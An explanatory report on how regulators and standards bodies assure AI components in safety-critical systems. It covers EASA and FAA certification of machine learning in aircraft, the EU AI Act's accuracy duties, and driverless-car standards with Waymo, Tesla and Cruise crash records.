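The AI technology in a component falls into one of three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a very small model they can check completely. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the component the properties it needs. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot identify such methods.

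A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1 and, at best, in Class II. If it is in Class III, TR 5469 offers no adequate way to use it at that level. The developer can sometimes move it to level C by adding a conventional safety function, such as a lidar-based emergency stop, so that the detector no longer has to provide one.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for worked examples. All three were still drafts in 2025. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use one when a subject is still developing or experts do not yet agree enough for a full international standard.

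### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes accuracy and robustness legal duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as controlling a water supply or selecting job applicants. Their providers have four main duties:

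- The system has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
- The instructions for use have to state its accuracy and the measures used.
- It has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this.
- It has to resist attacks, such as tampering with the training data or feeding the model inputs designed to fool it.

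If a system continues to learn in use, the provider also has to limit the risk that biased outputs return as training data.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider can't tell from the law whether 99% reliability is enough. A single limit could hardly suit both a water supply and a recruitment tool. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but it doesn't give a figure for that level either. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

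Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The draft for accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, and separate drafts cover risk management, data and cybersecurity. The standards are more likely to specify how a provider should choose measures, set thresholds and run tests than to set one failure rate for every use.

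The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC didn't open the first draft, on quality management, to public comment until October 2025. That month they also adopted special measures intended to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the duties, through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

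If CEN and CENELEC finish on time, providers of systems for sensitive uses will have about 11 months to apply the standards, minus the time the Commission takes to review them and publish the references. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write common specifications to replace them. A provider may also comply without either, but must then justify why the error rate it chose is appropriate.

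## Certifying machine learning in aviation

The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so the European aviation safety agency, EASA, decides what evidence a manufacturer must supply before installing a trained network in an aircraft. EASA is writing general rules first and plans to approve products under them, while the FAA in the United States started with individual products and expects general rules to follow. Both agencies are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

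### Learning assurance, step by step

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of manufacturers. The central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component has to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with data it has not seen before (generalisation) and with disturbed or unusual inputs (robustness).

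Engineers draw conventional development as a V, which runs down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W. The process applies to a "constituent", meaning the trained model plus the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs.

| Step | Evidence the developer has to produce |
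|---|---|
| Requirements and operational domain | Requirements for safety, security, function and monitoring; a range for each condition of use; quality requirements for the data; an expert review |
| Data management | Checks of sources and labels; separate training, validation and test sets; an analysis of how complete and representative they are |
| Training | The choice of model and settings; training curves; results on the validation set; evidence that the training is reproducible |
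| Model verification | Results on the test set; a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data; stability analyses |
| Implementation | A record of every change to the model for the aircraft's computer, and the effect of each |
| Verification on the target hardware | Evidence that the installed model still performs as the trained one did, then tests of the whole system |

A camera system that points out nearby aircraft to the pilot may use a model designed only for visibility of 8 kilometres or more, even if the aircraft is allowed to fly in haze with 5 kilometres of visibility. EASA accepts this narrower domain for the model, and asks for requirements on monitoring the domain and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The engineers also have to list conditions that matter only to the camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration. Later steps often create new requirements, which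 the developer must pass back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

One way to check that the data are complete is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million cells, so 100 images per cell requires 100 million images. With four ranges each, there are 4,096 cells and about 410,000 images are enough, but cells that broad can contain gaps that the count misses. The count also misses anything that nobody listed as a condition, such as the colour of the other aircraft. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

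Data that cover every combination of operating conditions are complete but may still be unrepresentative. If engineers collect the same number of samples for each combination, low sun in haze is as common in the test set as a clear midday sky, so they also have to compare the proportions in the data with those expected in flight.

For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data with the training and validation sets, and it should ideally consist of real recordings. These are expensive to collect for a system that detects other aircraft. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train such a system. If the company had instead used them all for testing and the system had missed none, it could have claimed with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one aircraft in about 5,700.

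Before training, the developer has to state which type of model and learning method it will use, how it will set the model's starting values and how much error is acceptable. EASA wants a model complex enough for the task but simple enough that training on a different sample of the data gives a similar result. A slightly less accurate model that still meets the targets may be the better choice if it is simpler, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain. The developer also has to confirm that the model can't keep learning in service.

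### Putting a number on generalisation

For model verification, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One formula in the concept paper is

G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where *G* is the gap, *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that such a model could be trained to label in every possible way.

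If *d* is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and δ is 0.1%, the formula limits the gap to 23 percentage points with a million training examples. Reducing that limit to 0.1 points would take about 170 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models, and for now it points to bounds based on a large separate test set. A standard formula of this kind limits the gap to about 0.2 points with a million independent test examples.

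If the developer sees the test results, changes the data or settings and trains again, the old test set may no longer be valid, and EASA warns that the developer may need a new one. For the camera system, that could mean another series of flights.

Developers have to analyse the stability of both the training and the finished model. They repeat the training with some examples replaced, some labels wrong or different starting values, and check that the result is similar. They also disturb the finished model's inputs across its whole operational design domain. The disturbances should be ones the aircraft will meet, so blur from a vibrating engine is more relevant than arbitrary changes to individual pixels.

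### From the trained model to the aircraft

Engineers often simplify a network to fit the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its weights less precisely. Suppose the camera system reports another aircraft whenever the network's score exceeds 0.5. An image that scored 0.501 on the developer's computer might score 0.499 on the aircraft's, and the pilot would get no warning. The developer therefore has to assess how each simplification affects the network's behaviour.

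Programmers then develop the code that runs the network under DO-178C, as they would any other avionics software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that following DO-178C can't show whether the installed model behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two after integration. EASA's process reuses the test set at this point. If the manufacturer later replaces an obsolete processor, it has to work out which parts of the evidence to redo.

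After approval, the system records data so that the manufacturer can monitor its safety and investigators can examine accidents. If a network is still too opaque to meet all the objectives, EASA expects other measures to reduce the remaining risk.

EASA's objectives leave many of the methods open and do not specify which tools to use, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes its own processes for meeting the objectives.

 

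### What EASA does not yet accept

In the same concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept only constituents with no items at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. EASA explained that there is little operational experience with its guidance and that there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

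The ceiling roughly matches what testing can show. The next table applies the failure-free bound to the FAA's limits for each class of failure.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed, at 95% confidence | Accepted at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | No |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Supervised learning only |
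| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Yes |

A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate the test hours needed for level C in one year, for level B in 100 years, and for level A in 10,000 years. EASA does not base its ceiling on this calculation, and regulators don't require such tests of conventional software either. They rely on development assurance, which works poorly on a trained network. At levels A and B, a manufacturer would therefore have neither a trusted development process nor enough test hours to compensate for the lack of one.

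A network that uses a camera to point out traffic to a pilot who is also looking outside might stay below the ceiling, but it would probably exceed the ceiling if it steered an aircraft with nobody on board. Evans reports that Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy software for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. An aircraft without a pilot could crash if one of these functions failed and nothing else caught the error.

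Aircraft designers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level than the function it serves, because an independent component would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within a learned constituent, so a manufacturer can't meet the ceiling just by making the network a small part of a larger system. EASA says it will revisit this rule as experience grows.

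### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA began later, in 2022, when an advisory committee recommended that it start work on AI assurance (Pham, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2024). Its roadmap, published in 2024, keeps existing certification processes wherever they work and introduces machine learning gradually, beginning with less critical functions. At first, the FAA will approve only "learned" systems, whose training is over, and not "learning" systems, which continue to change in use.

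When existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on new ones in an issue paper, a document that settles how one applicant may show compliance on one unusual point. On the panel Evans describes, Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist, said the FAA wants industry "to help teach the regulator" through such cases.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case. Collins Aerospace had a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot. Its conventional algorithm needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at design assurance level D. Collins chose this function because a failure would do little harm, which let Collins and the regulator concentrate on the evidence.

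Collins first gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings it used for training;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

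The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. No requirements were relaxed for the network, even though it was only one component of a larger software system. Kyle Ford of Collins said on the panel that the company had worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. He added that the network wasn't a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path.

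The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it was about as easy as such a case can be. Because the network replaced a known algorithm, Collins could in principle calculate the right answer for any input and produce as many test cases as it wanted. EASA makes an exception for networks of this kind and allows their test data to come entirely from an accurate model. A network that interprets photographs of the sky would be harder to test because nobody can calculate the right answers. The published accounts also come from Collins employees. An issue paper settles how to show compliance but does not approve a product.

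### Process evidence and product evidence

Manufacturers want to certify a system once and sell it on both sides of the Atlantic. They can do this for conventional software because US and European regulators both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) has been working since 2019 on an equivalent standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard follows a W-shaped process much like EASA's.

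The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. It has told industry that it wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the finished model, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. For a cruise-level adviser, they might look like this:

| Characteristic | Example |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the recommended altitudes match the correct ones in the data |
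| Behaviour | What the model recommends within its operational design domain, and what it does outside it |
| Expected error | How far off its recommendations are likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good its calculations are |
| Sensitivity | How much the recommended altitude changes if the aircraft's weight changes by 1% |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid weights, winds and temperatures |

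The argument for product evidence is that passengers' safety depends on the network in the aircraft, not on the records of its training. Two teams can follow the same process but start training from different random values and end up with networks that make different mistakes. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, similarly argues that systems with equivalent functions should meet the same safety requirements, whether or not they use machine learning.

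*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the FAA's Overarching Properties initiative, which began in 2016 and defined three properties that a finished product must be shown to have. The intended functions must be correct and complete, the implementation must carry them out correctly under foreseeable conditions, and anything in the implementation that those functions don't require must cause no unacceptable harm. According to the white paper, these properties are too abstract to use for certification without further detail. The third is especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can't tell which weights serve the intended function.

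SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee to an FAA meeting, defends the process approach. The committee argues that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the required rigour should depend on how a failure would affect the aircraft. It also calls its approach performance-based, so the draft considers the finished product as well.

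Process evidence can reveal faults that tests of the finished model miss. Suppose a camera network gets 5% of images wrong on new flights but only 0.1% on flights from its training data. If 80% of the test images come from those training flights, the measured error rate is about 1.1%. Repeating the test on the installed network would give the same misleading figure, and the problem would be visible only in the records of where the images came from.

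However, perfect records don't show how often the network misses an aircraft. A regulator needs test results to know whether the process produced a good model, but it also needs the process evidence to know whether it can trust those results. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which is partly a matter of process, so the two sides may differ more in emphasis than in principle. If they don't resolve the difference, manufacturers may have to do much of the certification work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would pay for the extra work, think it would probably make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft.

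### Where the rules stand

The joint standard is late. An older version of EUROCAE's web page gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

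The draft covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and in aircraft it goes no higher than level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. For air traffic control, which uses separate scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 concept paper allowed. The draft leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

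EASA wanted the standard in time to support its own rules, and it published the first proposal for these, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision. It includes supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

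On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be somewhere else or absent altogether. EASA (2026) describes the document as a "vector of exploration".

Until its rules are final, EASA handles applications individually, through special conditions and other project-specific documents based on the concept paper. In practice, this approach is closer to the FAA's than the two agencies' plans suggest. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of that year. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 describes its recent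 AI work in detail but mentions no approval.

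## Driverless cars: standards, approval and the safety record

Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve a trained neural network, but driverless cars that depend on such networks already carry passengers in several American cities. The largest American operator, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. No federal agency tested how well its cars drive before they entered service.

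### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Four standards cover the risk that a driverless car will hit a pedestrian in dark clothing crossing an unlit road. Which one applies depends partly on why the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as one that keeps a driverless car from detecting a pedestrian at night. Analysts applying the standard would give this hazard the top rating for severity because the pedestrian could die, for exposure because cars often drive at night, and for controllability because there is no driver to brake. Those ratings put the hazard at level D, the highest, and each step down on any of the three scales would lower the level by one. Engineers then list the faults that could cause the hazard, such as a loose camera cable, a memory error or a crashed program, and design checks that detect each fault and stop the car. Salako and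 Muhammad note that ISO 26262 also requires evidence about individual software components, including written safety requirements and unit tests. For driverless cars, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes also measuring how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the camera, computer and code all work as designed but the network still misses a pedestrian. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the weakness, such as dark clothing or glare from oncoming headlights. They might then add a thermal camera, lower the car's speed on unlit roads or exclude those roads from its operational design domain. They also have to search for unknown triggers, and keep searching after the car is in use. Most of what went wrong in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe falls under this standard, since the sensors had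 detected Elaine Herzberg and the software followed its design.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive a component's safety requirements from sources including its intended function, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered in operation. For the pedestrian detector, these might include a maximum miss rate at each distance on unlit roads and a minimum number of training images of people in dark clothing. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ordinary software that adjusts the camera image before it reaches the network stays under ISO 26262, even if that software is part of the AI system.

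*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap in this arrangement. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the AI component, but neither it nor the two older ISO standards specify what that acceptable risk is. Suppose the car may hit a pedestrian at night once in 100 million miles, and a pedestrian crosses its path in the dark once in 1,000 miles. The car can then fail in only one of 100,000 such encounters, and engineers can divide that allowance between the detector and the other components.

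UL 4600 leaves the figure to the developer too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the author of the safety case defines "safe" and must argue that the car meets that definition. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, because many small risks can together make a car dangerous, and it provides long lists of topics to consider. For the missed pedestrian, the safety case would combine the checks for broken cameras, the night-time tests and the detector's miss rate with matters outside the software, such as who cleans the lenses. It should also cover what the car does after it has hit somebody, which mattered a great deal for the company Cruise.

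### Three routes to approval

US law doesn't require manufacturers to follow any of these standards. The United States mostly relies on oversight after release, while the UN rules and Britain's planned system require official approval before release.

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal equipment and crash-protection standards; some states also require permits | The company reports crashes; NHTSA can investigate and require a recall |
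| UN regulation | An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and reviews its safety case | The manufacturer monitors the cars and reports significant safety events; the cars record data |
| Britain (planned) | Type approval, then government authorisation that the car can drive itself safely and legally | A regulator can impose sanctions, investigators examine incidents, and the government reports each year on the fleet |

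In the United States, federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards whatever software drives it. Zoox, an Amazon company, needed an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers and brakes, only because its vehicle has an unusual body with no steering wheel or pedals. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026 on condition that the agency can authorise Zoox's operations in stages. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), but it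 still needs permission from individual states.

In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The agency is now funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards. Its proposed rules on brakes and its October proposal on lamps (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026) mainly remove requirements that make no sense for a car without a driver.

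The UN regulation would apply in countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries would recognise each other's approvals. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would enter into force in about a month, but it hasn't. The United Nations' formal notice of 30 July (2026) still lists it as a draft, number 185. It will take effect only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries have objected after six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A parallel text is an optional template for countries outside this system, such as the United States and China.

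To get UN approval, a manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves each manufacturer to explain how it defines that driver, without presuming that any one approach is best. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different levels of safety, unless the approval authorities insist on similar definitions.

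Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same phrase. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, proposes ten principles for judging whether a car drives like a careful and competent person. They include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. No vehicle had been listed as automated by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026), and the full framework is expected in late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

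The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, human crash rates vary by road type, and police records are unreliable in some regions. The government prefers to test behaviour, and argues that cars which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a reference driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

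Behaviour tests work for people partly because a learner driver who handles forty minutes of traffic sensibly probably also knows not to drive over someone lying in the road. A learned system that drives perfectly for forty minutes could still do so. A regulator that relies on behaviour tests therefore needs to cover a far wider range of situations than a human driving test does, and to monitor the cars closely after approval.

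### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage and compares them with human driving in the same areas. These are the figures to June 2026:

| Severity | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | About 180, against about 1,020 expected |
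| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | About 80, against about 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 3, against about 58 |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. The largest reduction in injury crashes is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 compared with a benchmark of 404. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes compared with a benchmark of 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. The smaller reduction would make sense if many of them are other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which a careful driver can do little to prevent.

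Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. They make four main adjustments:

- They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles, to match most of Waymo's driving.
- They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.
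- They raise the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.
- They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. If a city centre has six injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have two, and people do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. A fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8.

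These choices affect the size of the advantage, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. The advantage varies more by location. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the advantage is 90% there and 71% in Phoenix. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

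*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* applied these methods to the first 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, but they published the study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Other researchers can check the crash counts against NHTSA's published reports, though the mileage comes from Waymo.

IIHS's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and also found a large advantage. Its researchers judged which of the reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have told the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. This smaller reduction is consistent with Waymo's figures, because IIHS included many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

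Newer cars explain little of the difference in safety between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people, so it still doesn't represent the careful driver described in the UN and British rules. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Yet under the draft British principles, comparisons should be with human drivers who are unimpaired and not distracted. To match Waymo's injury rate, those drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average. That seems unlikely for the cities in the data, but this is a judgement.

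### Why the figures for deaths are weak

The table's last row combines serious injuries with deaths and is based on three crashes. If the benchmark is right, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the advantage is clear but its size is uncertain. The row could also be missing crashes, and one more would raise the rate by a third. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and it records a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

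Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone, and it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. At the 2025 national average, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another vehicle. The Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either crash. If these are the only two deaths, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the national average to more than twice that average. The national average includes freeways and rural roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city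 streets.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, since human drivers often kill people by speeding or driving drunk. But reconstructions of crashes that people caused can't include new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

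The figures also pool many versions of the hardware and software. Waymo defends this as normal in road-safety research and points out that splitting the data would weaken each comparison. It uses its internal safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready. The software driving a passenger in October 2026 therefore accounts for only a small part of the 271 million miles, if any.

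### What other operators have published

No other American operator's data allow a comparable analysis. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including some with a person supervising, but could not calculate rates because neither company's mileage was available.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to watch the road. Its reports to NHTSA listed nine crashes from July to November, and a chart Tesla published suggests its cars drove about 500,000 miles in that period. That is about one crash in 55,000 miles, but the reports include very minor contact. IIHS judged that only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it examined were likely to be police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about two police-reportable crashes, or one in 250,000 miles, which is about the human rate that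 IIHS's figures imply. Two crashes are too few to tell whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Tesla also had the descriptions of its 2025 crashes withheld as confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge which were serious. The employees in the cars may also have prevented other crashes.

Tesla publishes much larger figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. In late 2025, it claimed about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. But the customer has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figure measures the driver and software together and can't show how often the software would crash alone.

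### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had driven about 5 million driverless miles when one of its cars seriously injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which braked but ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misidentified the crash as a side impact and lost track of her.

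In this case, the fallback of pulling over caused further injury, though it is sensible after most minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar event with serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a company would have a 5% to 40% chance of seeing one in its first 5 million miles. Over the distance Waymo's fleet has now driven, the expected number would be 3 to 27.

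California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault was repairable, and Cruise had updated the software by November 2023. But Cruise had lost regulators' trust, and a system that lets companies certify themselves and correct faults later depends on companies reporting honestly to regulators.

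### Waymo's recalls and the school buses

When NHTSA and a driverless-taxi company agree on a recall, the company usually updates the software without taking the cars back, often before it files the recall. Waymo's first recall, in early 2024, came after one of its cars in Phoenix misjudged how a pickup truck being towed backwards and at an angle would move, and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo running the same software hit the same pickup. Later recalls concerned a car that drove into a telephone pole and others that hit gates and chains.

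Waymo's school-bus recall in December 2025 was its fourth recall in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 times in one autumn when a Waymo failed to stop. Nobody was hurt, but in one case a student was still in the road, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported.

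The cars had detected that they should yield, but Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a waiting car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, the many millions of miles driven by earlier versions were no evidence about it.

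Waymo had installed a repair by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that Waymo's safety chief said the repair had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours a day, while children were travelling to and from school. That would have removed most of the danger immediately, without relying on the repair.

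The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to federal investigators' findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). This time the mistake was human. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a comparison with surrounding drivers would hardly have counted against Waymo, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

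In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the repair had worked, because most of the recorded incidents happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

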